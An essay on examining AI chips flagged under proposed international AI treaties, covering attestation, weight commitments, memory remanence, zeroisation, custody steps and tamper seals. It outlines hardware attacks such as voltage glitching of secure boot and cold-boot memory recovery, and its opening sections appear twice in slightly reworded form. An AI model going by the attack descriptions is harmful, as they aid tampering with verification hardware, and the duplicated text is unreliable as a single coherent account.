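# Forensic examination of flagged AI chips without exposing model secrets

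## What a flagged chip is and whose secrets it holds

Researchers have proposed several treaties under which states would limit how they develop advanced AI and would check on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and observes that most rely on control of hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, or accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can count ideas or lines of code. Under such a treaty, an AI chip would sit behind a seal in a data centre its owner has declared and would send out signed reports about itself. A flagged chip is one whose seal, reports or records give inspectors grounds to investigate.

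A flagged chip may hold part of a company's most valuable model, data from that company's customers, the chipmaker's trade secrets and perhaps a government's military work. Investigators have to find out what happened to the chip without exposing any of this. If nobody minded what they saw, it would be fairly ordinary forensic work.

Suppose a declared data centre houses 10,000 accelerators, and one night one of them reports a broken seal. Its records stop for six hours and then resume. The operator says a technician opened the enclosure to replace a leaking cooling part.

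A repair is a plausible explanation for a flag. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the protective enclosure, and the hardware inside it sometimes fails. But a claimed repair could also hide tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that chips log every time they power on or off, and that owners explain each period when a chip was off, because someone who wants to tamper with a chip will probably switch it off first.

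The chip could have computed very little of importance in those six hours. By the figures in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, a single Nvidia H100 would need about 3,640 days to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is more than 14,000 times the length of the gap. The worry is what the technician may have done to the chip. Someone with the enclosure open might copy the key the chip uses to sign its reports and forge them from then on. Someone might also steal a model, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough for that. The same technician may also have visited a thousand other chips whose seals failed to trip.

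### The parts of an accelerator

The chip package contains a processor, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) while the processor works on them. Large models do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and give each chip one. Each shard is a list of millions or billions of values that changes with every step of training. A flagged chip from a big training run holds a fragment of the model, while one that was serving a small model may hold that entire model.

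Firmware is the low-level code that starts and manages the chip. It runs on its own small processors. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 of these on each chip, and one of them can access everything on the chip, including the memory. This makes firmware a good place for a treaty's record-keeping, but also the thing a cheat would most want to replace. Many chips therefore have secure boot, which blocks any firmware without an approved signature, normally the maker's. *Technical Options* describes the usual physical attack on secure boot. The attacker swaps the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check wrongly passes. The attack requires physical access to the hardware, so an open enclosure is cause for concern.

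The root key is a secret key built into the chip, and the chip's signatures derive their authority from it. The enclosure is any physical barrier around the hardware. Designers have considered enclosing a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. If one weight in a billion changes, the hash changes, and nobody can recover the weights from it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that secret key and has not been altered since.

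A hash can serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware copies the chip's shard of weights, *w*, at random moments and computes the hash *h* = H(*w*). The chip keeps *h* in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights stay with the developer. If a dispute arises months later, the inspectors have *h* and can demand the data behind it. The developer cannot substitute more innocent-looking weights, because no other set will match *h*.

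Hashes hide model weights well because nobody could guess the weights, but they hide short records badly. Someone who suspects that a log entry reads either "training" or "idle" can hash both words and see which hash matches. A well-designed commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip hashes its firmware, then signs both the hash and the number with a key derived from the root key. The inspector then compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

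The accelerator with the broken seal might well pass this test the next morning, but that would only be evidence of its state at that time. A cheat could have loaded other firmware at midnight and restored the approved version before dawn. A person who has copied the root key can also produce a perfect attestation without the chip. To detect the firmware swap, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests an irreversible hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip spends on firmware without a proper signature. The counter would not protect against the use of a copied key.

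### Four separate questions

Investigators might ask four questions about the accelerator. It helps to keep them separate, because an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

| Question | Methods that answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone open the chip or its enclosure? | Inspecting the seal; reading the tamper log, a protected record of seal, sensor and firmware events | What the person did inside |
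| Was the firmware genuine? | Attestation; tests in a neutral laboratory against a reference chip, one of the same model that all sides accept as genuine | Whether genuine firmware ran a forbidden workload |
| What did the chip compute? | Opening encrypted audit records held in escrow; rerunning part of the declared work | Whether the chip also did work that left no record |
| Is the circuit the approved one? | Taking the chip apart, imaging its layers and comparing them with the approved design | Everything the chip ever ran |

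The answers also depend on one another. An audit record is only as trustworthy as the firmware that wrote it, and the attestation of that firmware is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. The key is secure only if nobody has gained access to it, and all of this assumes that the circuit has no hidden back door. A broken seal therefore casts doubt on every statement the chip signs afterwards, while a hash that reached the inspectors' server the day before the break keeps its full value as evidence. In the case of the leaking cooling part, much depends on exactly when the seal broke.

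Baker and colleagues point out that firmware verifies itself in secure boot, so malicious firmware might hide its own traces. To be sure, investigators might have to strip down and scan the memory that holds the chip's first start-up code, which would destroy the hardware. Rerunning can test only the hours for which the owner has declared some work. The owner declares that nothing ran during the six silent hours, so there is nothing to rerun, and an independent power meter on the rack would be better evidence.

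### The owners of the secrets

The data centre operator can hand over the board, but most of what is on it belongs to other people.

The developer worries most about the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model, and Shavit notes that copies can then spread undetectably. Training data, code and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) are also worth protecting, because a rival can learn from them how to build both this model and the next one.

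Users enter information into the model that they would not show to an inspector. Baker and colleagues mention medical records and classified intelligence, and note that some AI companies sell a service under which they retain no data. A treaty that requires a company to store users' data for later checks creates a risk of leaks before any investigation begins.

The chip maker wants to keep its circuit design and its keys secret. A thief who steals the root key from one chip can impersonate that chip. The key the maker uses to sign firmware is more valuable to a thief, who could use it to pass off false firmware as genuine on every chip that trusts the maker. Baker and colleagues say that much of the leading chip makers' intellectual property has reportedly been stolen already, which may limit the harm of showing some of the designs to inspectors. I doubt this would reassure a maker asked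 to show its designs to a rival's government.

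## What a flagged chip is and whose secrets it holds

Researchers have proposed several treaties under which states would limit how they develop advanced AI and check on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that most rely on controlling hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, or accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than ideas or lines of code. Under such a treaty, an AI chip would sit behind a seal in a data centre that its owner has declared and send out signed reports about itself. A flagged chip is one whose seal, reports or records give inspectors grounds to investigate.

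A flagged chip may hold part of a company's most valuable model, data from the company's customers, the chipmaker's trade secrets and perhaps a government's military work. Investigators need to find out what happened to the chip without exposing any of these. If nobody minded what they saw, this would be fairly ordinary forensic work.

Suppose a declared data centre houses 10,000 accelerators, and one of them reports a broken seal during the night. Its records stop for six hours and then resume. The operator says a technician opened the enclosure to replace a leaking cooling part.

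The repair story is plausible. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the protective enclosure, and the hardware inside does sometimes fail. But a repair is also good cover for tampering. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that chips log every time they power on or off, and that owners explain each period when a chip was off. This would make it harder to switch a chip off secretly and tamper with it.

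Whatever the chip computed in those six hours matters very little. Based on figures in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, a single Nvidia H100 would need about 3,640 days to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. That is more than 14,000 times the length of the gap. The worry is what the technician may have done to the chip. Someone who opened the enclosure might copy the key the chip uses to sign its reports, then forge reports from then on. They might also steal a model, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough for that. The same technician may also have visited a thousand other chips whose seals failed to trip.

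### The parts of an accelerator

The processor does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it in the same package hold the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) while the processor works on them. Large models do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and give each chip one. A shard is a list of millions or billions of values that changes with every step of training. A single flagged chip from a big training run therefore holds a fragment of the model, although a chip that was serving a small model may hold all of it.

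Firmware is the low-level code that starts the chip and manages it. It runs on small dedicated processors. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 of them on each of its chips, where they power a control unit that can reach everything on the chip, including the memory. This makes firmware a good place for a treaty's record-keeping, and also the part a cheat would most want to replace. Many chips have secure boot, which blocks any firmware without an approved signature, normally the maker's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the usual physical attack on secure boot. The attacker swaps the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass. The attack requires physical access to the hardware, so inspectors should take an open enclosure seriously.

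The root key is a secret key built into the chip, and it is the basis for trusting the chip's signatures. The enclosure is the physical barrier around the hardware. Designers have considered enclosing a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. If one weight in a billion changes, the hash changes, and nobody can compute the weights from the hash. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that secret key and that no one has altered it since.

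A hash can serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware copies the chip's shard of weights, *w*, at random moments and computes the hash *h* = H(*w*). The chip keeps *h* in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights stay with the developer. If a dispute comes up months later, the inspectors hold *h* and can demand the data behind it. The developer cannot substitute a more innocent set of weights, because nobody could find another set with the same hash.

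Hashing hides model weights well because nobody could guess them, but it hides short records poorly because their contents can be guessed. Someone who suspects that a log entry reads either "training" or "idle" can hash both words and see which hash matches. Mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing it for a commitment prevents this.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip hashes its firmware and signs both the hash and the number with a key derived from the root key. The inspector then compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

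The accelerator with the broken seal might well pass this test the next morning, but that would only be evidence about its state at the time of the test. A cheat could have loaded other firmware at midnight and restored the approved version before dawn. A person who has copied the root key can also produce a perfect attestation without the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests an irreversible hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip spends on firmware without a proper signature, which would address the firmware swap but not the stolen key.

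### Four separate questions

Investigators could have four questions about the accelerator. It helps to keep them separate because people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Question | Methods that answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone open the chip or its enclosure? | Inspecting the seal; reading the tamper log, a protected record of seal, sensor and firmware events | What the person did inside |
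| Was the firmware genuine? | Attestation; tests in a neutral laboratory against a reference chip, one of the same model that all sides accept as genuine | Whether genuine firmware ran a forbidden workload |
| What did the chip compute? | Opening audit records from escrow, where they lie encrypted until agreed conditions arise; rerunning part of the declared work | Whether the chip also did work that left no record |
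| Is the circuit the approved one? | Taking the chip apart, imaging its layers and comparing them with the approved design | Everything the chip ever ran |

The answers also depend on one another. An audit record is only as trustworthy as the firmware that wrote it, and the attestation of that firmware is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. The key is secure only as long as nobody has gained access to it, and all of this assumes that the circuit has no hidden back door. A broken seal therefore casts doubt on every signed statement the chip makes afterwards, but a hash that reached the inspectors' server the day before keeps its value as evidence. In the case of the leaking cooling part, much depends on exactly when the seal broke.

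Firmware is also hard to check because, as Baker and colleagues point out, secure boot relies on firmware to verify itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own traces. To be sure, investigators might have to strip down and scan the memory that stores the first code the chip runs at start-up, which would destroy the hardware. Rerunning can test only the hours for which the owner has declared some work. The owner declares that nothing ran during the six silent hours, so there is nothing to rerun, and an independent power meter on the rack would be better evidence.

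### The owners of the secrets

The data centre operator can let examiners in and hand over the board, but most of what is on it belongs to other people.

The developer worries most about the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model, and Shavit notes that copies can then spread undetected. Training data, code and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) are also worth protecting, because they would help a rival build the next model.

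Users have typed things into the model that they would not show an inspector. Baker and colleagues mention medical data and classified intelligence, and note that some prominent AI companies let customers opt out of data retention entirely. A treaty that requires a company to store users' data for later inspection creates a risk of leaks before any investigation begins.

The chip maker's secrets are its circuit designs and its keys. Someone who steals the root key from one chip can impersonate that chip. The maker's firmware-signing key is more valuable, because a thief could use it to pass off false firmware as genuine on every chip that trusts the maker. Baker and colleagues say that thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading AI chip designs already, which may limit the harm of disclosing some of them, though this may not reassure a maker asked to show its designs to a rival's government.

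The state has military and intelligence workloads to hide, and sometimes even the fact that a given data centre runs them. It also has reason to fear the investigators, because monitoring equipment, or anything an inspector plugs into a flagged chip, could conceal functions for espionage or sabotage. Nuclear arms control has for decades dealt with the risk from inspectors themselves by having the host country's representatives accompany them everywhere.

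The parties with a stake in a flagged chip object to different parts of an examination. Inspecting the seal reveals almost nobody's secrets. Opening the audit records worries the developer, the users and perhaps the state, but the chip maker has less reason to object. Cutting up the chip mainly threatens the maker's secrets, because strangers will photograph its circuit. The operator also loses a device worth perhaps $30,000, while the developer loses little if the memory is empty. Whose consent investigators need therefore depends on the question they are trying to answer.

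### Examination in the main proposals

In Shavit's plan, physical examination is routine. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs that someone has tampered with the logging. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation. But most such attacks leave physical marks that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, and the plan relies on this. The inspector can come to the data centre, or the operator can remove the storage and send the chip to a neutral site. The number of samples needed is manageable for very large training runs. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁶ operations among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need some 60 samples a year, compared with more than 24,000 for a run the size of GPT-3.

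*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, publicly auditable "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the data going in and out, and could certify a claim, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computation, without giving further details. If someone broke in, the device would wipe its secrets, including its signing key.

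The wipe protects the developer but hinders a forensic examiner. A wiped device cannot sign statements about its past or decrypt records that only its key could open, so any evidence investigators will need has to leave the chip beforehand or sit in storage that the wipe does not erase. The FlexHEG reports still leave room for examination afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests having each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating when the signal fails to arrive. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to be perfect, and they want random inspections for tampering and a trusted facility that destroys failed devices.

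Baker and colleagues come closest to describing what should happen to the operator with the leaking cooling part. They set out six largely independent layers of verification, from security features on the chip to whistleblowers, and then describe how to handle an ambiguous finding. The verifier first asks for clarification, which here might mean the repair order and the old part. Next comes a focused investigation, with more frequent sampling around the suspicious spot. If that fails, the verifier and the owner can agree to let the compliance tests release more information and to let people, starting with the owner's employees, read the owner's declarations. The final step is for the verifier to read the code directly, which the researchers acknowledge would breach confidentiality. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters during the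 inquiry.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals. Six provide for challenge inspections, which are prompted by a suspicion, and three provide for rerunning declared workloads. The comparison does not list laboratory examination of a suspect chip.

### What exists in December 2026

No treaty limiting AI development is in force, so no inspector has examined a flagged chip under one. Some of the components for such an examination are already on the market, including secure boot, attestation and Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties feed secret data to an agreed program and receive only its result. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot to test AI models confidentially. But in 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and Baker and colleagues judged that the security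 features of that generation of AI chips and the next were unlikely to be robust.

IBM and Private Machines protect small cryptographic processors with enclosures that respond to a break-in. Engineers would have to adapt these enclosures to the shape and heat of an accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a mutually trusted device that records a data centre's traffic. Inspectors could visit data centres today, according to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it also cites a judgement by Brundage and colleagues that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes destructive tests on hardware samples, is not yet feasible. The chip industry takes chips apart to find faults and to fight intellectual property lawsuits, but nobody has done so to settle a dispute between treaty parties.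 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues), likewise finds that verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Legislators have made the most progress on a narrower problem, verifying where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats location checks as a key proposal for enforcing American export controls. The Chip Security Act would require such checks or an alternative, and in November 2026 Congress was still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately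 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee text that Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) also allows periodic on-site audits. These audits are meant to establish whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination, so a chip with a broken seal would pass if it had never left its rack.

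## What evidence survives in the chip and how it is taken into custody

Cutting power to a flagged chip usually erases its most valuable secrets within seconds or minutes, but much of the useful evidence is held in small stores that keep it for years. This makes the investigators' job easier.

| Where evidence may lie | What may be there | How long it lasts without power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on the processor | Values in use at that instant, keys | Milliseconds at room temperature |
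| Stacked high-bandwidth memory | Weights, users' data, running programs | Probably seconds, perhaps minutes |
| Flash | Firmware, settings, logs | Years |
| Fuses | Identity, keys, permanent settings | Indefinitely |
| Board controllers | Error counts, running time, serial number | Years |
| Host machine and network | Job records, traffic samples, power readings | As long as someone keeps the files |

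### How fast each memory empties

The processor's own memory is static RAM, or SRAM. In *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues wrote a picture of Einstein into the SRAM of a small microcontroller, cut the power for a set number of milliseconds and read the picture back. At room temperature the picture began to distort after about 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C it survived almost perfectly for 600 milliseconds. Among three separate memory chips, those with smaller transistors lost their data sooner. An accelerator's transistors are much smaller still, so it would presumably lose its data faster. However, SRAM often has its own supply line, and its contents survive if someone keeps that line powered while the rest of the chip is off.

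High-bandwidth memory is a stack of dynamic RAM, or DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every cell about every 32 milliseconds, but data can survive for seconds or longer after refreshing stops. For *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007 and found that memory at normal operating temperature took between 2.5 and 35 seconds to decay completely. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C with upside-down cans of air duster, typically fewer than 1% of bits decayed in ten minutes. A module in liquid nitrogen lost 0.17% of its bits in an hour.

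Newer memory mostly loses its data faster. Engineers at the firmware company 3mdeb tested 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules, the kinds in recent PCs and laptops, at about 18 to 19 °C for *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025). Most modules lost everything within a few seconds, some before the engineers could switch the power back on. But one 4 GB module kept some data for up to two minutes, while an 8 GB module from the same product family lost nearly everything at once. The engineers ran each test only once, and the results varied so much that it would be unwise to guess how an untested memory behaves.

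Stacked memory may well behave differently again. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) stopped refreshing HBM2, an older generation of stacked memory, but left the power on. After 1.17 seconds, 0.013% of bits had changed, and after 10.53 seconds, 0.134% had. These figures may not hold with the power off, because some of 3mdeb's modules lost everything in an interruption too short to time.

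Investigators would also struggle to read whatever remained. Halderman and colleagues could move a memory module from one computer to another, but stacked memory sits in the same package as the processor, so investigators would have to restart the chip to read it. NVIDIA describes a routine that scrubs error-correcting memory whenever the driver starts. Switching a chip off and on again therefore probably destroys the evidence in its main memory, unless the maker signs special firmware that skips this step.

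### Evidence that outlasts a power cut

Flash keeps its contents without power, and data can remain after a file is deleted. The Register's *Flash drives dangerously hard to purge of sensitive data* (2011) reported research in which up to 75% of the data in deleted files could still be on a drive. Some drives reported a secure erasure when copies remained. Damage may not destroy the data either. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) mentions a laboratory that rebuilt a memory chip from a crashed aircraft to recover its data. Fuses last longer still, because the maker blows them once to record a value and nobody can restore them, though reading them directly may require a microscope.

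The most convenient evidence is probably in a small store on the board that NVIDIA calls the InfoROM. Its "black box" record includes the cumulative time that the driver has been running. Data-centre boards also keep lifetime counts of memory errors, which the owner cannot clear with the standard tool on recent generations. When a row of memory fails, the chip replaces it with a spare. On the A100 and H100, these replacements are permanent, and up to 512 are possible. The management controller can read the number of replacements through a separate channel, without help from the main driver. None of this reveals model weights or users' questions. However, the InfoROM's integrity test is a checksum, which can catch accidental damage but may not stop a forger who can rewrite the store and recompute the checksum.

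Host records can reveal more about the work itself, but the owner can remove them more easily. If the operator has switched on NVIDIA's process accounting, the machine lists each program that used the chip and how long it ran. New entries eventually overwrite the oldest, and an administrator can clear the list with one command. Records made by other devices are safer. Baker and colleagues propose devices outside the chip that log samples of its network traffic and sensors that record its power draw. Investigators could compare both records with the declared workload. If these logs are stored elsewhere, a technician who opens the chip's enclosure has no access to them.

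### What one chip can expose

Suppose the flagged chip was serving a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 140 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, according to NVIDIA, so the operator might split the model evenly across eight chips. Each chip would then hold 17.5 GB of weights, and an image of one chip's memory would expose an eighth of the model. The rest of the memory may hold users' conversations from the time of capture.

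An eighth of a model is of little use by itself, but eight images, one from each position in the split, would give the whole model. The images could come from different copies in different months, because operators run many copies of a popular model and the weights stay the same for as long as that version is in service. If one seal encloses a tray of eight accelerators, an investigator who images the tray gets the whole model at once. On a chip with more than 140 GB of memory, one image might be enough.

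Partial decay gives the developer only limited protection. At the error rate that Olgun and colleagues measured after 10.53 seconds without refresh, and assuming random errors, about 98% of the two-byte weights would have no wrong bits. That might be good enough for a thief. For a short time after refreshing stops, the contents could therefore be more useful to a thief than to investigators, who could no longer match the memory to an earlier commitment.

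### Erasing secrets without erasing evidence

The wipe in the FlexHEG design is an example of zeroisation, the automatic erasure of secrets when a device detects tampering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes one possible trigger, in which any damage to the packaging disturbs an electric current running through it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deleting the key that a GPU needs to start up, and notes that some commercial security modules already use zeroisation. Overwriting a large memory takes longer than deleting a key. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) tests a faster way to overwrite memory, which activates up to 32 rows at once to copy one row of meaningless data into the others. The memory needs power while this happens. For chips that might be misused afterwards, Petrie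 and colleagues add the option of permanently disabling them by blowing many microscopic fuses.

If opening the enclosure wipes the chip, an operator who opens it to repair a leaking cooling part loses evidence that might have cleared them. The blank chip would look the same after an honest repair as after a failed attack. A dishonest owner could also run a forbidden workload, break the seal to erase the evidence, and blame a careless technician. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit self-contained so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This stops an outside saboteur, but not an owner who can open the enclosure.

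The simplest remedy is to erase the weights and keys but keep a signed log in a separate store. Inspectors can still check old entries with the public key after the device has destroyed its signing key. Before deleting that key, the device could sign one last entry recording which sensor fired, though a very fast attacker might exploit the slight delay this adds to the wipe. Someone with the enclosure open could also destroy the log, so the device should send a hash of it to the inspectors' server every few minutes. Inspectors would then notice if someone had shortened or replaced the log.

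Other remedies have worse trade-offs. If an enclosure shows signs of tampering but wipes nothing, the evidence survives, but a thief could still take the weights. An encrypted copy of the whole memory would preserve more evidence than a log, but it would include the weights, which somebody might one day decrypt, and many developers would probably refuse to allow it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a third kind of enclosure, which contains a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key by measuring tiny manufacturing differences. Tampering alters these measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key. The enclosure needs no battery, so it protects a chip even when the chip is switched off. But anything encrypted with the key is lost too, so the designer would have to avoid encrypting the tamper log with it.

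A signed log with regular outside hashes looks like the best trade-off, though it still needs testing on accelerators. Treaty rules could also make deliberate wiping less attractive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off AI hardware whenever the treaty body cannot get sufficient assurance about its use. Inspectors or approved devices would check that it stayed off. An owner who wiped a chip to hide something might therefore lose the use of it.

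### Taking the chip into custody

The procedure below, untried on AI chips, combines existing proposals with ordinary practice in computer forensics and arms control.

1. Freeze the chip. The operator stops sending it work, and nobody restarts it, updates it or touches the board while a camera or an inspector watches. If the chip is running, it should stay powered for now, because switching it off would empty the memory before anyone could record its state. Freezing prevents an overnight clean-up, but the owner may already have removed anything they could reach between the flag and the inspectors' arrival.

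2. Record the state. Investigators photograph the seal, compare the printed serial number with the digital one, request a fresh attestation, and copy the board's error counts and running time. They also copy the relevant host logs. The firmware then hashes the memory contents together with a secret random number. The investigators take the hash, and the developer keeps the number and a copy of the memory on its own premises. Both sides sign the list of what they have recorded. This stops the owner from swapping the data later and protects them from invented findings, although false firmware could still supply a false hash.

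3. Let the owner clear the agreed memory under observation. For memory that depends on power, this can mean switching off and waiting. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends two minutes for ordinary modules at room temperature. An hour would cost almost nothing and leave a wide margin, as long as the owner's representative makes sure that nobody cools the chip. Drives that hold weights can stay on site under seal, since erasing flash is unreliable. This step prevents investigators from carrying away the model. It also allows the owner to remove malicious code that existed only in memory, and the copy and hash from the previous step are the only protection against that.

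4. Apply both sides' seals to the same container. Neither side can then open it alone without leaving signs, if the seals are good. The owner cannot quietly remove a part, and the investigators cannot quietly plant one.

5. Transport the chip with both sides present. Shavit notes that operators can usually remove the servers easily, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance of chips in transit. The chip travels without mains power, so any battery that runs its tamper sensors has to outlast the journey. A temperature recorder should go with it, because heat can remove traces of wear. These precautions make substitution difficult, and the owner should have nothing left to remove unless they can defeat the seals and the escort.

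6. Open the container jointly. Both sides compare the seals with the photographs and repeat the earlier readings before anyone begins an examination. This prevents later arguments about whether damage happened in the data centre, on the road or in the laboratory. The owner's representative could still spoil evidence by handling the chip, so the laboratory's staff should do the handling while both sides watch.

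*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a private key or a physical unclonable function (PUF) a better way to identify a chip than a basic serial number, which a determined cheat could defeat. A chip that has zeroised itself may no longer have its key. It may still have a natural fingerprint, because each SRAM cell tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, whenever the power comes on. The pattern differs from chip to chip, but it can identify the chip only if someone recorded it when the chip was new.

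Developers will probably argue most about the third step, yet investigators may lose very little by it. In the case of the leaking cooling part, the technician presumably switched the chip off before opening the enclosure, so the contents of its main memory had decayed long before the records resumed, and anything there now was written later. The board's records, the firmware in flash and the logs on other machines are much better evidence of what happened during the six hours, and the owner can clear the weights without altering any of them.

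### Wear as evidence of use

Chips age as they run. Fast-moving electrons lodge in the insulating layers of transistors, and currents slowly shift metal atoms in the wiring. Gutmann reports that electrical measurements can show how much stress a transistor has undergone and for how long. In principle, examiners could tell whether a chip that its owner declared an unused spare had been running for a year.

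The best-developed methods use the start-up values of SRAM. A new memory starts with roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones, and years of holding the same values change that ratio. *Silicon Dating* (2020) uses this change to classify devices as new or recycled. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) estimates how long a device has been in use. It studied embedded devices that had aged in real deployments, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested their methods on artificially aged chips.

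Results from these small devices may not carry over to an accelerator. Its stacked memory, for example, seems a poor measure of how long the chip has been used. Olgun and colleagues kept four HBM2 chips powered on for seven months and measured how often repeatedly accessing some rows caused errors in neighbouring rows. The error rate rose in 18,713 rows but fell in almost as many, 17,973. A usable test would need reference chips with known histories, because heat and voltage also affect ageing, and even then it would estimate only total use. Six hours is about 0.02% of three years' service, so wear could not show what happened while the enclosure was open.

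An owner might also be able to remove some of the traces by heating the chip. In older SRAM tests that Gutmann describes, changes in read speed caused by a few minutes of stress took nearly two months to disappear at 20 °C, but only about an hour and a half at 75 °C. An accelerator that runs hot might lose such traces without anyone intending it.

Wear can also reveal secrets. Gutmann describes a 1980s security module for bank PINs whose master keys had burned into its memory so deeply that they reappeared almost intact at power-up. In *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), researchers stored images in ordinary memory chips, aged the chips artificially and partly recovered the images by combining the start-up values of several chips. A key that sits in the same cells for years is more exposed than weights that pass quickly through a processor's memory, which should leave little behind.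 A chip maker would therefore have good reason to keep examiners from reading the start-up values of cells that hold keys.

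## Tamper seals and sealed tamper logs

A seal shows that someone has opened an enclosure, and a tamper log records when. Evidence on how well they work comes mainly from nuclear inspections and from small processors that protect cryptographic keys, not from AI chips.

### Seals

Hymel's *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (2014) defines a seal as a device that leaves lasting evidence of entry, and notes that seals are not locks. Passive seals, which work without power, include one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used since 1966 in checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It is a metal cap that holds the ends of a wire loop. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) traces the design to a seal of the American tax service. The IAEA photographs the random scratches and solder smears inside each cap. Inspectors later detach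 the seal and take it to headquarters, where staff compare the inside with the photographs. A thief who cut the wire and fitted a new cap would have to copy these marks to avoid detection.

Staff typically checked about 20,000 caps a year this way, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. The IAEA has since introduced a passive seal no larger than a coin, which inspectors can check on site. Either seal would show that someone had opened an accelerator's enclosure since the last inspection, but not on which day.

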